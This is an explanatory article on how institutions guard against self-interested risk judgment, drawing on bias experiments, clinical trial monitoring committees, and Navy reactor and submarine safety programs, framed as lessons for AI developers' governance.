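# Institutional safeguards against biased risk judgment at AI developers

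## How self-interest distorts risk judgment and what an organisation can change

Institutional safeguards against biased risk judgment are the bodies, rules and procedures that a company or its regulator sets up so that the people who profit from a product do not make the final judgment about how dangerous it is. Monitoring committees in clinical trials, risk officers in banks and outside inspectors in many industries serve this purpose. More recently, frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have set up similar committees and written similar policies.

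A developer has to judge whether each new model is safe enough to train further, use inside the company or release. The evidence is usually ambiguous because it consists of test results that can be interpreted in several ways and forecasts of harms that have not yet happened. Delay costs the company money and helps its competitors, and the people who make the judgment mostly work for the company and often own shares in it.

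The main worry about such a judgment is motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. Unlike a liar, a motivated reasoner believes the answer they give. People who merely lack information err in both directions and do better when they get more of it, but a motivated reasoner errs towards the convenient answer and can do so even with complete information. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call the process "moral seduction" and use it to explain why professionals often do not know how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. Penalties for fraud may deter liars and training may help people who lack information, but neither does much to correct a biased judgment that someone sincerely believes.

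### A role is enough to bias a judgment

The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, with several colleagues, ran a series of experiments on one mock lawsuit, in which a plaintiff sues a defendant for $100,000 after a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Both players read the same case materials, guessed how much a judge who had also read them awarded the plaintiff, and then tried to settle out of court. In the early runs, the plaintiffs' guesses averaged almost twice the defendants'. Players who learned which side they were on only after reading the materials showed no such bias, which suggests that the distortion arises during the reading, before anyone has argued for a side. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attributed the bias to selective evaluation of information and also documented it in negotiations between teachers' unions and school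 boards in Pennsylvania.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tested a way to reduce self-serving bias. They assigned 98 MBA students to opposing sides of a simulated lawsuit, in 49 pairs, and gave each pair 30 minutes to settle. Each side was charged $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes of delay, and students earned a reward for accurately guessing the judge's award. In 23 of the pairs, both students first read a short note saying that disputants tend to overlook the weaknesses in their own case, then listed those weaknesses. The two sides' guesses differed by an average of $4,676 in these pairs, compared with $21,783 in the others. Only 4% of the pairs that listed weaknesses failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others.

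The note alone might explain this result. It warned plaintiffs that awards often fall below their expectations, and defendants that awards often exceed theirs, so some players may have adjusted their guesses in response. But the researchers had already tried telling players about the bias, and it changed neither the guesses nor the settlements. Players expected their opponent to be biased and seemed to think themselves immune. The writing therefore seems to have mattered, although 49 pairs of students is a small sample for a general rule.

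Professional training does not seem to remove the effect either. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors at one of the Big Four accounting firms five hard cases in which the accounting rules left room for judgment. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. Auditors assigned to the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, against 21% for those assigned to the investor. Their own valuations also favoured the company, but that difference was not statistically significant. The manipulation was only a line or two of text on a questionnaire, and the auditors had reason to be on guard. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after it was convicted of obstructing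 justice.

The auditor experiment cannot distinguish bias from a deliberate wish to please. Two further experiments by Moore and colleagues, with 112 people in each, do more to separate them. Participants played the buyer or seller of a company, or an agent advising one of them. After giving public advice, each agent wrote a private valuation that only the experimenter would see, and earned a bonus if it was close to the $14 million figure set by a panel of accounting and finance professors. Agents who had only been slanting their advice to please a client should have stopped doing so in the private valuation. In the first of these two experiments, the sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents knew that their role had affected them but badly misjudged how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuation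 by $0.13 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

The same experiment varied how the agents were paid. Some received a flat fee, some a share of the client's result, and some the prospect of future business. The private valuations did not differ significantly between these groups, and even agents on a flat fee were biased. Taking away a safety team's bonus or shares may therefore leave much of the bias in place if the team still sees itself as working for the launch. The experimental result needs some caution because there were only 56 agents across the three pay schemes and the sums were a few dollars. It provides little evidence about how a large shareholding affects someone's judgment.

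### Disclosure can make advice worse

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. The idea is that readers who know about an adviser's conflict will discount the advice. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested whether readers discount it enough and whether disclosure changes the adviser's behaviour.

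In their experiment, 147 students estimated the value of six jars of coins. The "estimators" saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for accurate estimates. The "advisers" examined the jar closely and sent a written suggestion. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. Others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and the experimenters disclosed this conflict to half of the estimators who faced it. All advisers also recorded a private best estimate and could earn a bonus for its accuracy. Cain gives the full results in a dissertation also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. The jars held $18.16 on average.

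| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Advice above adviser's own private estimate | Estimator's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate guess | $16.48 | $0.82 | $5.25 |
| High guess, not disclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 | $5.14 |
| High guess, disclosed | $24.16 | $7.10 | $6.69 |

Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. After a warning, estimators moved about $2.50 further from the advice, but the advice had gone up by $4. Cain suggests that advisers may exaggerate strategically, to offset the discount they expect, or may feel morally licensed to exaggerate because the other person has been warned.

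The coin-jar design has a flaw. Nearly everyone underestimated the value of the jars, so inflated advice sometimes pushed estimators nearer the truth by accident, which is why honest advice and undisclosed biased advice produced about the same error. Cain therefore repeated the test with 261 people, using the sale prices of houses in Pittsburgh, which participants could judge much better. Conflicted advisers suggested $236,137 on average without disclosure and $255,394 with it, while advisers whose pay depended on accuracy suggested about $204,500. This time the estimators discounted the advice significantly and in the right direction, but disclosure affected each side's earnings much as it had in the coin-jar test.

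Later experiments have had mixed results, with some researchers finding that feedback, sanctions or professional norms offset the harm. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that the favourable experiments make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose, a sign readers don't have when the bias is unintentional. This criticism seems right for technical risk reports, because someone who learns that a company profits from its own favourable safety assessment still cannot tell how much to discount it.

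### Which kinds of accountability help

Another possible remedy is to make people answer for their judgments. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments on this in 1999 and found that the effects of accountability vary. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of it do not improve judgment. For accountability to help, people need to know in advance that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whom they respect and whose views they do not know, and they must not feel pressure to defend something they have already said or done.

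The timing of accountability matters because people can use the same mental effort either to think or to justify. Sluga's *Hour of Judgment* describes one of Tetlock's experiments, in which people who had to justify their conclusions were less swayed by the evidence they saw first, but only if they were told about this requirement before they saw the evidence. Holding people accountable only after a decision tends to produce better excuses. Some experimenters have found that it even deepens commitment to a failing project, although Sluga notes that an attempt to replicate that result failed.

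The audience's views matter because people who know what the audience wants to hear can satisfy it most easily by agreeing. *Do the Right Thing* reports an experiment with staff of several advertising agencies, which is a useful check on studies that used students. Accountability sometimes led these professionals to stress what the people they answered to would find acceptable rather than the most accurate information. A safety team works under close to the worst conditions in this literature when it writes its report after the company has set a launch date, for a chief executive whose wishes everybody knows.

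There is less agreement about whether to hold people accountable for their methods or their results. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, weigh the two for intelligence agencies. Reviews of method can lead analysts to spend their effort on looking rigorous, while reviews of results reward luck and encourage gaming. At the food company H. J. Heinz, division managers received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year, so they shifted the timing of shipments and prepaid for services to produce a steady rise. A later forecasting experiment, *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, supports combining the two. Forecasters held accountable for both method and accuracy were more accurate than those accountable for method alone, and shared knowledge better than those accountable only for accuracy.

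### Five features of independence and the three lines model

A company can decide who judges a risk, when they judge it, and whom they answer to, but it cannot rely on telling its staff to be objective. A risk assessor here means any person or body, inside or outside the company, that judges how dangerous a product or decision is. An outsider can check five features of the assessor's independence.

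- **Who appoints them.** An assessor who owes the post to the head of the product has an audience with known views.
- **Who pays them.** This covers salary, bonus and shares, and for an outside firm the hope of being hired again.
- **What they may see.** If the product team selects the evidence, its bias reaches the assessor already built in.
- **What they may stop.** Some assessors can block a release; others can only advise against it.
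- **What they may publish.** An assessor who can speak publicly answers to a wider audience than the management, and management knows it.

An assessor can be strong on one feature and weak on another. For example, a university laboratory that tests a model for free does not depend on the developer for salaries, but it may see only what the developer sends and have no power to delay anything.

Large firms most commonly organise risk work using the three lines model. The people who run the business form the first line and manage the risks their own work creates. A second line of risk and compliance staff advises and monitors them and challenges their decisions. Internal auditors form the third line and report to the board of directors instead of management. Banking supervisors promoted the model after the 2008 crisis. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, three quarters said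 their organisation followed it. Some scholars now propose it for AI developers.

The second line is the model's weak point on the five features. Risk staff belong to management, so the executives who answer for growth usually appoint and pay them. These staff may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. Critics add that when several groups are in charge of a risk, each can assume that another has dealt with it. The third line is better protected, but its auditors may lack the technical knowledge to challenge an engineer. The model is popular, but there seems to be no good study of whether it lowers risk. Its effect is hard to study because firms implement it in very different ways and researchers cannot assign companies to it at random.

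### What counts as evidence that a safeguard worked

That gap is typical. The most direct evidence would be a changed decision, where managers planned to go ahead, the assessor objected, and they then delayed, altered or dropped the plan. Records from before the objection matter a great deal, because afterwards everyone tends to remember having had doubts. A changed decision is not necessarily a better one, since an assessor can also block something harmless.

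More accurate forecasts come closer to showing better judgment. If insiders state in advance how likely a failure is, someone can later compare those probabilities with what happened and with the forecasts of people who had no stake in the outcome. Tetlock and Mellers warn that managers can inflate accuracy scores by adding easy questions or by counting errors as "almost right". A randomised comparison, like the one in the mock lawsuit, is the best protection against wrong conclusions about causes. It is practical for a procedure that a company can apply to some projects and not to others. It is close to impossible for a board of directors, and most evidence about boards comes from case histories.

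A clean safety record is much weaker evidence of careful risk assessment than it looks. Suppose a careful assessor lets a disaster through in 1% of releases and a careless one in 5%. The careful assessor has a 90% chance of ten clean releases in a row, and the careless one has a 60% chance. Ten clean releases therefore raise the odds that the assessor is careful by a factor of only 1.5. Ruling out the 5% rate with the usual 95% confidence would take 59 clean releases, assuming every release carries the same risk. That assumption is probably false for AI models, because each generation can do things the previous one could not, so a good record with weaker models is little evidence that the next will be safe.

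A poor record can also mislead. Tetlock and Mellers point out that a sound warning may look wrong because someone acted on it, and that an unlucky shock can discredit a sound analysis. So neither a single accident nor a decade without one is enough to show whether a safeguard worked. In both cases, the useful evidence is what the assessors knew and said at the time, and whether anyone acted differently as a result.

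## Independent data monitoring committees in clinical trials

Clinical trials leave unusually good records of what risk assessors knew and when they knew it. The evidence is largely counts of deaths and illnesses, and in many large trials an independent data monitoring committee reviews those counts on dates fixed in advance. The sponsor, usually the company that makes the drug or the public agency that runs the trial, does not see the results as they accumulate. In most such trials, patients and their doctors do not know who is taking the drug and who is taking a placebo, so the committee is often the only group that can compare the two before the trial ends.

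Outside advisers to the US National Institutes of Health proposed independent data monitoring committees in 1967. They reasoned that somebody had to watch a trial's results in case the treatment was killing people, but that those who designed and ran the trial might not interpret the results objectively. Drug companies did not widely adopt the practice until the 1990s.

### How a committee works

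The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new drugs, sets out the procedure in its 2006 guidance, *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees*, and in a proposed 2024 replacement, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials*.

The sponsor or the committee first drafts a charter, and both agree to it before anyone analyses interim results, ideally before the first patient enrols. The charter lists the questions the committee will address, when it will meet, what data it will receive, who may attend each part of a meeting and what the committee may recommend. Because the rules are written down, neither side can easily change them once the results begin to favour someone.

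The sponsor normally picks the committee's members. There can be as few as three, mostly doctors who specialise in the disease, with at least one biostatistician. The FDA advises sponsors to exclude anyone who is enrolling patients in the trial or who has a continuing financial relationship with the company beyond the fee for serving. It also warns against appointing people known to have strong views on the treatment, because they have an "intellectual" conflict of interest. Under the 2006 guidance, a sponsor may keep a member with a lesser conflict if it tells the other members. The coin-jar experiments suggest that this disclosure is weak protection.

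Next, a statistician combines the patients' outcomes with the secret list of who received which treatment, and prepares tables comparing the groups. The statistician is not a committee member and ideally has no part in managing the trial. Traditionally, the trial's own statistician prepared these tables, which causes problems if the trial has to change. For example, if a better diagnostic test appears halfway through, the managers may consider adopting it. A statistician who has seen the results knows which choice would make the drug look better, and the FDA points out that even a facial expression could reveal this to the managers.

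In the open session of a committee meeting, members discuss recruitment, dropouts and data quality with the sponsor. In the closed session, only the members and the statistician meet to compare the groups. Afterwards the committee sends the sponsor a recommendation, usually a single sentence advising it to continue the trial as designed. If members want a change, they explain why but reveal as little of the data as they can.

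The comparison matters because many side effects look like ordinary illness. People with diabetes often have heart attacks, so a doctor whose patient has one during a trial of a diabetes drug cannot tell whether the drug caused it. Someone has to count the heart attacks in each group to see whether those taking the drug have more.

Of the five features of independence, the committee is strongest on access to information. It is weaker on appointment and pay, and for this reason the FDA concedes that committees are "rarely, if ever, entirely independent" of the sponsor. But keeping the results from the sponsor does much to make up for this weakness. In the mock lawsuit, players became biased by reading the evidence after they knew which side they were on. A drug company's staff know their side from the start, but they cannot interpret results in the company's favor if they have not seen them.

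### Why repeated looks need stricter tests

A committee that checks a trial's results repeatedly is more likely to see a false positive. If a drug does nothing, a single test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of suggesting that it works. Testing five times at equal intervals during the trial, and stopping at the first significant result, raises that chance to about 14%. If each test used a separate set of patients, the chance would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. It is lower here because each test includes all the patients from the earlier tests, so the results tend to agree.

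The statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a widely used correction for repeated looks at the data in 1979. It uses the z-score, the difference between the groups divided by its standard error. Chance alone produces a z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction 5% of the time. For five equally spaced looks, the O'Brien-Fleming boundary at look k is 2.04 × √(5/k).

| Look | Share of data collected | z-score needed to stop | Equivalent p-value | Chance of a false positive so far if every look used the 5% level |
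|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.000005 | 5% |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.0013 | 8% |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.008 | 11% |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 0.023 | 13% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 0.041 | 14% |

Because of the square root, a drug in effect needs as large a total lead over the placebo after the first fifth of the trial as it would need at the end. Few ineffective drugs would reach that lead by luck, and the chance of a false positive over all five looks stays at 5%. The final test is only slightly stricter, requiring a z-score of 2.04 instead of 1.96.

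Committees cannot always space their interim analyses equally, because they do not know how quickly patients will fall ill. Gordon Lan and David DeMets developed a method that "spends" the permitted 5% risk of a false positive gradually as the expected deaths or illnesses occur, regardless of when the committee meets.

These boundaries are advisory. Committee members may continue a trial after its results cross the boundary for benefit, for example if a side effect worries them. They usually need less proof to stop for harm than for benefit. The FDA endorses this asymmetry, although it means that a committee will sometimes stop a trial of a harmless drug because of deaths that occurred by chance.

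### The heart drugs that doctors trusted

In the 1980s many doctors gave the drugs encainide and flecainide to heart attack survivors who had extra heartbeats. Patients with more of these beats were about four times as likely to die, and the drugs suppressed the beats very well, so doctors widely believed that the drugs saved lives. Earlier trials had not shown this. In June 1987 the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency, began enrolling patients in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which compared these two drugs and a third, moricizine, with placebos.

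In *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, DeMets and Friedman describe in detail what the committee saw. The investigators had planned to test only whether the drugs helped. At its first meeting, three months before enrolment began, the committee asked for stronger proof of benefit and added a boundary for harm, which its members did not expect to need.

In September 1988 the committee saw its first results, from 1,147 patients. There had been 3 sudden deaths in one group and 19 in the other. If the drugs had no effect, a split this uneven in either direction would occur in about one in 1,200 trials. To stay objective, the members had decided to look at the groups under coded labels, so they did not know whether the drugs were preventing deaths or causing them. They had the right to break the code but chose not to, because 22 deaths were only about 5%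 of the number they expected by the end of the trial. They agreed to meet again in six months.

The centre that collected the data kept its own monthly totals, and in late January 1989 it warned the sponsor that the gap between the groups had grown. On 2 March the committee learned which group was taking the drugs. It asked staff to verify the treatment codes and check the clinics for unreported deaths. At its meeting on 16 and 17 April it recommended stopping encainide and flecainide. By then 56 patients on those drugs had died, against 22 on the matching placebos. The sponsor learned of the recommendation that day and the investigators the next, and the organisers quickly warned the public because many people outside the trial were taking the same drugs. In the final count, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died or had a cardiac arrest, against 26 of the 743 on placebo.

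It is hard to say whether the committee should have acted in September. Once staff had found the late reports, the count for that date became 10 deaths against 22. Chance produces a gap of that size about once in 20 trials, and it would not have crossed the boundary for harm. DeMets and Friedman argue that the committee would have been in a very awkward position if it had stopped the trial on the first figures and the evidence had then weakened. Doctors who believed in the drugs might also have kept prescribing them. These are fair reasons for continuing the trial but poor reasons for leaving the code unbroken, because members who knew that the 19 deaths were in the drug group could have ordered the search for missing reports months earlier. The FDA now recommends that committees have access to the real treatment assignments, partly because a trend towards harm calls for a faster response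 than an equal trend towards benefit.

The committee let the moricizine part of the trial continue because the few deaths so far slightly favoured that drug. It also recommended giving patients either moricizine or a placebo during the first two weeks. In the original design, everyone took an active drug during this phase, so nobody could tell whether the drugs were killing people at the start. By July 1991, 15 patients on moricizine and 3 on placebo had died suddenly during their first two weeks, and the committee recommended ending the trial.

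The committee clearly changed decisions here and corrected a belief that most specialists in the field shared. But the sponsor was a public agency that did not profit from the drugs, so the case provides little evidence about commercial pressure.

### Torcetrapib and a company with a great deal to lose

Pfizer had a large financial stake in torcetrapib, a drug that raised "good" cholesterol. According to Mail & Guardian's *Pfizer withdraws heart drug* (2006), the main trial cost $800 million and the company intended to apply for a licence the following year. The trial enrolled 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease. All took atorvastatin, which Pfizer sold as Lipitor, and about half also took torcetrapib.

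The committee reviewed safety data every month. Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007) recounts that about a month before the trial ended, the committee officially told Pfizer there was no reason to stop, and that nobody at the company had access to the results before 2 December 2006. The next analysis showed 82 deaths among patients taking torcetrapib and 51 among the others. If the drug had no effect on survival, a gap that large would arise by chance slightly less than 1% of the time. The committee recommended ending the trial, although evidence of that strength would have fallen far short of the threshold for stopping early for benefit at the first or second look in the table above.

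Pfizer announced on Saturday 2 December that it had heard from the committee that day, although the medical magazine Patient Care said the committee had reported to Pfizer late on Friday. Either way, Pfizer acted within about a day. It stopped every torcetrapib trial, which was more than the committee had advised, and told the FDA that afternoon.

This is one of the closest cases in any industry to a documented change of decision, since Pfizer's plans were public before the committee objected and the company dropped them at once. However, Pfizer had little choice. Once an independent committee had reported 31 extra deaths, continuing would have invited regulators to intervene and patients' families to sue. The case therefore does not show that Pfizer's managers could judge their own drug fairly. The arrangement did not require them to, because the first comparison they saw came with a recommendation.

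### The Vioxx committee

A committee monitoring another company's trial saw a statistically stronger warning and let the trial continue. In 1999 Merck began the VIGOR trial, which compared its painkiller Vioxx with an older one, naproxen, in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. The trial showed, as Merck had hoped, that Vioxx caused less stomach damage. But in November 1999 the monitoring committee learned that 79 patients taking Vioxx had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 taking naproxen. The groups were nearly equal in size, so chance alone would produce such a gap less than once in 1,000 trials. The committee later asked Merck for a plan to analyse the heart problems separately.

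National Public Radio reported in 2006 that the committee's chair and his wife had owned about $73,000 of Merck shares, and that he had signed a consulting contract with the company around the time of the trial. Either tie would fail the FDA's recommended screening.

Nobody can show that these ties affected the decision, and there was a reasonable argument for continuing. VIGOR compared Vioxx with naproxen and had no placebo group. Naproxen acts on blood clotting somewhat as aspirin does, so it might have been preventing heart attacks while Vioxx had no effect on the heart. Merck favoured this explanation when it published the results. Motivated reasoning is most likely to affect a judgment when the evidence supports two readings and one is much more convenient for the sponsor, and a chair who owns shares in the company is badly placed to resist it.

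Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after the monitoring committee of a later trial recommended stopping the trial. Because that trial compared Vioxx with a placebo, the extra cardiovascular events could not be attributed to a protective effect of the comparison drug. The different outcomes of the two trials may therefore owe as much to the comparison group, which the sponsor usually chooses, as to the people on the committees.

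### The AstraZeneca vaccine trial

Committees normally make no public comment while a trial is running, but one committee's objection to an AstraZeneca announcement became public in March 2021. On 22 March the company announced that its Covid-19 vaccine had been 79% effective against symptomatic illness in a large, mainly American trial. That night the monitoring committee wrote to the company and to the government agencies supporting the trial. It was concerned that AstraZeneca had used outdated information, and it estimated the vaccine's effectiveness at 69% to 74% on more recent data. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, one of those agencies, published this concern within hours.

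AstraZeneca replied that its figure came from a planned interim analysis of data up to 17 February. By 25 March it had released a new figure of 76%, based on 190 cases of illness instead of 141. The peer-reviewed paper later that year gave 74%. The dispute was over a few percentage points, and no one involved doubted that the vaccine worked. But committees very rarely try to change a company's public claim, and this board did so within three days.

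The board could do this because the institute, not AstraZeneca, had convened it to oversee several of the vaccine trials that the US government supported. Its members could therefore complain to an agency that had no vaccine to sell and was free to publish. A committee that a company appoints for a single trial usually reports to that company alone.

### Advice from people the sponsor pays

Under both versions of the guidance, the committee only makes recommendations, and the sponsor decides whether to stop the trial. This is less of a weakness for safety warnings, because federal rules require the sponsor to investigate whether the finding behind the recommendation counts as a serious and unexpected reaction to the drug. If it does, the sponsor must report it to the FDA and to the doctors running the trial, even if it rejects the committee's advice. Ethics boards at the hospitals can then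 withdraw their approval.

Control over the evidence is a subtler problem. Many sponsors hire contractors to run their trials, and they can also hire specialist firms to administer the committees, such as Advarra, which has done this for more than two decades. *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* (2026), by two Advarra executives, sensibly recommends that sponsors write down in advance what will happen if they disagree with a committee. But such firms depend on sponsors for future contracts. The FDA acknowledges that an outside statistician hired by the sponsor may feel some of the same pressures as an employee. Experiments by Moore and colleagues suggest that paying a flat fee may not remove the bias either.

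A contractor can weaken a committee by supplying late or badly organised tables, even if it hides nothing. Even in the arrhythmia trial, which had an attentive data centre and a public sponsor, the September 1988 tables did not include 10 of the 32 sudden deaths that had occurred, and 7 of those 10 were in the same group.

US regulations require a committee only for emergency research in which patients cannot give consent, and the FDA's guidance is not binding. The 2006 version advised against committees for most trials. The 2024 draft "strongly recommends" one wherever patients risk death or serious illness, extends the warning about financial ties to cover ties to the sponsor's direct competitors, and discusses committees that oversee all the trials of a drug together. The draft drew objections from industry. Medical device makers, for example, complained that the FDA had written it mainly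 with drugs in mind, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The FDA says the draft is not yet in effect, and Advarra's executives confirmed at the end of July 2026 that it was still not final, so the 2006 guidance continues to apply.

### Whether committees improve decisions

Nobody seems to have randomly assigned trials to have a committee or not, and few ethics boards would allow it for dangerous treatments. When the British research group DAMOCLES reviewed the subject in 2005, it had to rely largely on surveys, interviews, a few case studies and research on how small groups make decisions in other settings. Case histories like those above are also a skewed sample, because a committee that lets a harmful trial run to its planned end attracts little notice.

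There is better evidence on decisions to stop a trial early because the treatment seems to work. Bassler and colleagues (2010) compared 91 trials stopped early for benefit with 424 completed trials on the same questions. The reported benefits were much larger in the trials that stopped early. If completed trials showed a 20% reduction in a risk, the stopped trials would typically have shown a reduction of about 43%. The exaggeration was greatest in trials with few deaths or illnesses, and having a formal stopping rule made no clear difference to its size.

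Some overestimation of benefit is unavoidable in trials stopped early, since a trial is more likely to stop when luck has made the treatment look good. O'Brien-Fleming boundaries limit how often a useless drug passes, but they do not correct the overestimated benefit of drugs that pass. A committee can therefore follow its rules and still leave doctors with too favourable a view of a treatment.

Researchers could test the effect of conflicts of interest more directly by giving the same interim tables to panels with and without ties to the sponsor and seeing which panels voted to stop. Moore and colleagues used a similar design when they gave the same accounts to auditors in different roles. Completed trials would provide realistic tables and final death counts for checking each panel's vote.

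## The US Naval Reactors program and NASA's attempt to copy it

The US Navy's nuclear propulsion program, known as Naval Reactors, designs, buys, tests and maintains the reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers, and also decides whether they are safe. Engineers who build a reactor have to see its test results as they arrive, whereas a drug company can leave the interim results of a trial to outsiders. By 2003 the Navy's reactors had run for a combined 5,400 years or more without a reactor accident.

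In February of that year, the space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing seven astronauts. The investigators presented the Navy as a model for NASA, mainly because of how they thought it handled technical authority. This is the power to set and waive engineering requirements, held by someone not responsible for cost or schedule. A waiver lets a project use hardware that fails a requirement, so whoever grants waivers decides how much risk to accept, and even strict requirements give little protection if a manager with a deadline can waive them.

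### How Naval Reactors works

Admiral Hyman Rickover founded the program in 1948 and ran it until 1982. When he retired, President Reagan signed an executive order to preserve the director's powers, and Congress later put them into law. Admiral Frank Bowman, the director at the time of the Columbia accident, told Congress that the director serves for eight years as both a four-star admiral in the Navy and a deputy administrator in the Department of Energy (DOE), which owns the program's laboratories (Bowman, 2003, *2003 Bowman Testimony House Committee on Science*). Eight years is long enough for a director to face the consequences of many shortcuts, and a superior in one department cannot easily rush a director who also answers to the other.

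NASA and the Navy had begun comparing their safety practices six months before the accident. NASA (2003) described Naval Reactors in a progress report on this exchange, and a Naval Reactors official vouched for the description's accuracy. Naval Reactors had about 380 staff at headquarters and another 240 in field offices at laboratories, shipyards and contractors' plants. The field staff work for headquarters, not the site they watch. At shipyards they inspect work on any of the three daily shifts, usually without warning, and can stop an unsafe operation. The head of each field office writes to the director every two weeks and speaks to him privately.

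Technical decisions go through a written procedure. An engineer at one of the program's two laboratories writes a recommendation without first asking headquarters what it would approve. The document includes any colleague's dissent and the reasons for not following it. At headquarters, the responsible engineer consults specialists, drafts a reply and circulates it for signature, with a pink copy for the director, who can put the reply on hold. Each specialist must be satisfied with the action as a whole as well as the part in their own field. If they cannot agree, the objectors write a formal dissent and the director decides. Headquarters still expects laboratory staff to object if they think the reply is wrong.

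The engineer knows in advance that expert readers will want reasons and is not supposed to know which answer they would prefer, as in the experiments where accountability improved judgment. When nobody dissents, managers have to look for the weaknesses themselves. Bowman told his staff that he was uncomfortable if he heard no differing opinions on an important decision.

A reactor safety section takes part in these reviews. Its head isn't responsible for delivering equipment and so feels less pressure to trade safety against cost. The section has no veto, and NASA's team called it "one of many equals" because the program holds every engineer responsible for safety. The companies that run the laboratories are paid their costs plus a fixed fee, with no bonuses, so they gain little by finishing early.

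The site representatives are strong on two of the five features of independence, access to information and authority to stop work. But the director who appoints them must also deliver working reactors to the fleet, and secrecy limits what anyone in the program can publish.

### SUBSAFE and the loss of Thresher

The Navy does separate builders from judges in SUBSAFE, a different program that covers flooding. It began after the submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive in April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last shipyard visit, inspectors tested 145 of them, on the understanding that the tests would not delay the ship. About 14% of those tested were substandard, which implied more than 400 bad joints in the whole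 submarine. The Navy thinks at least one probably burst and flooded the engine room.

The Navy created SUBSAFE within two months, solely to keep water out of submarines and make sure that a flooded one can surface. Technical authorities set the requirements and approve any exceptions, program managers handle cost and schedule, and a safety office audits the work. All three take part in certifying a submarine, and any of them can stop the process until their concern is resolved. Certification also depends on signed records of materials, welds and tests, so even a perfect weld does not count without a record.

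Sullivan counted 16 American submarines lost outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years, and only one in the following 40 years, Scorpion in 1968, which the Navy had not certified under SUBSAFE. But most of the earlier losses happened before the end of the Second World War, in much more primitive submarines. From 1946 until SUBSAFE began, the Navy lost three submarines in about 18 years. If the program had made no difference and the four post-war losses had fallen at random over the 58 years to 2003, there would be about a 9% chance of at least three falling in the first 18 years. One of those three submarines sank after battery explosions and another after a collision, neither of which SUBSAFE is meant to prevent. The program probably did make submarines safer, since it fixed faults like the ones found in Thresher, but the loss figures are weaker evidence of this than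 Sullivan's comparison suggests.

They are even weaker as evidence for separation. The safety office became an independent organisation only in 1985, so its independence cannot explain the first 22 years of the record. Even then, it sat in the same directorate as the managers of major submarine overhauls. The Navy strengthened the office because the program was slipping. Reviews in the mid-1980s found complacency after years of success, and Sullivan said people had begun to treat standards as goals instead of firm requirements.

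Oversight that relies on records can fail when the records are false. From 1985 to 2017, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength and toughness tests on steel castings for Navy submarines. A colleague at the foundry, rather than the Navy's oversight, exposed her.

### What the Columbia investigators found

During Columbia's launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit to assess the damage, but managers refused. The engineers then had to prove that the damage was dangerous without the pictures that might have proved it. In its *Report Volume I* (2003), the Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected that NASA had reversed the burden of proof, since managers should have demanded evidence that the shuttle was safe. Safety staff belonged to the main groups that discussed the foam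 strike, but they said very little.

The board attributed this silence partly to funding. The shuttle program bought its safety services from offices at NASA's space centres, so safety staff depended for money on the managers they oversaw. At Johnson Space Center, one official represented the centre, the shuttle program and NASA headquarters on safety. He also ran a supposedly independent review before each launch that covered his own work.

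Waivers had become routine at NASA. Its list of critical items included 4,222 whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of these, and more than a third of the waivers had gone ten years without a review. NASA's benchmarking team had already found a likely reason. NASA often wrote requirements it expected some hardware to miss, and the program manager then signed the waivers. The Navy tried to write requirements its engineers could meet. Naval Reactors almost never approves a waiver, according to DOE's *Meeting Summary* (2003) of a public hearing on nuclear oversight.

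NASA had tried a separate safety office before. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission called for an independent safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA set up the office but made it responsible mainly for policy, while safety staff at the space centres still got most of their funding from the programs they checked. Government auditors criticised this arrangement in 1990, but NASA kept it. By Columbia's last flight, the safety office had existed for more than 16 years but lacked the money and technical staff to challenge the shuttle program.

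The Columbia Accident Investigation Board made three recommendations about the organisation:

- A new technical authority should set standards, decide what counts as an anomaly, verify that each shuttle is ready to launch, and hold the sole power to grant waivers. Headquarters should fund it directly, and it should have no responsibility for schedule or program cost.
- The headquarters safety office should have its own budget and direct authority over the shuttle program's safety staff.
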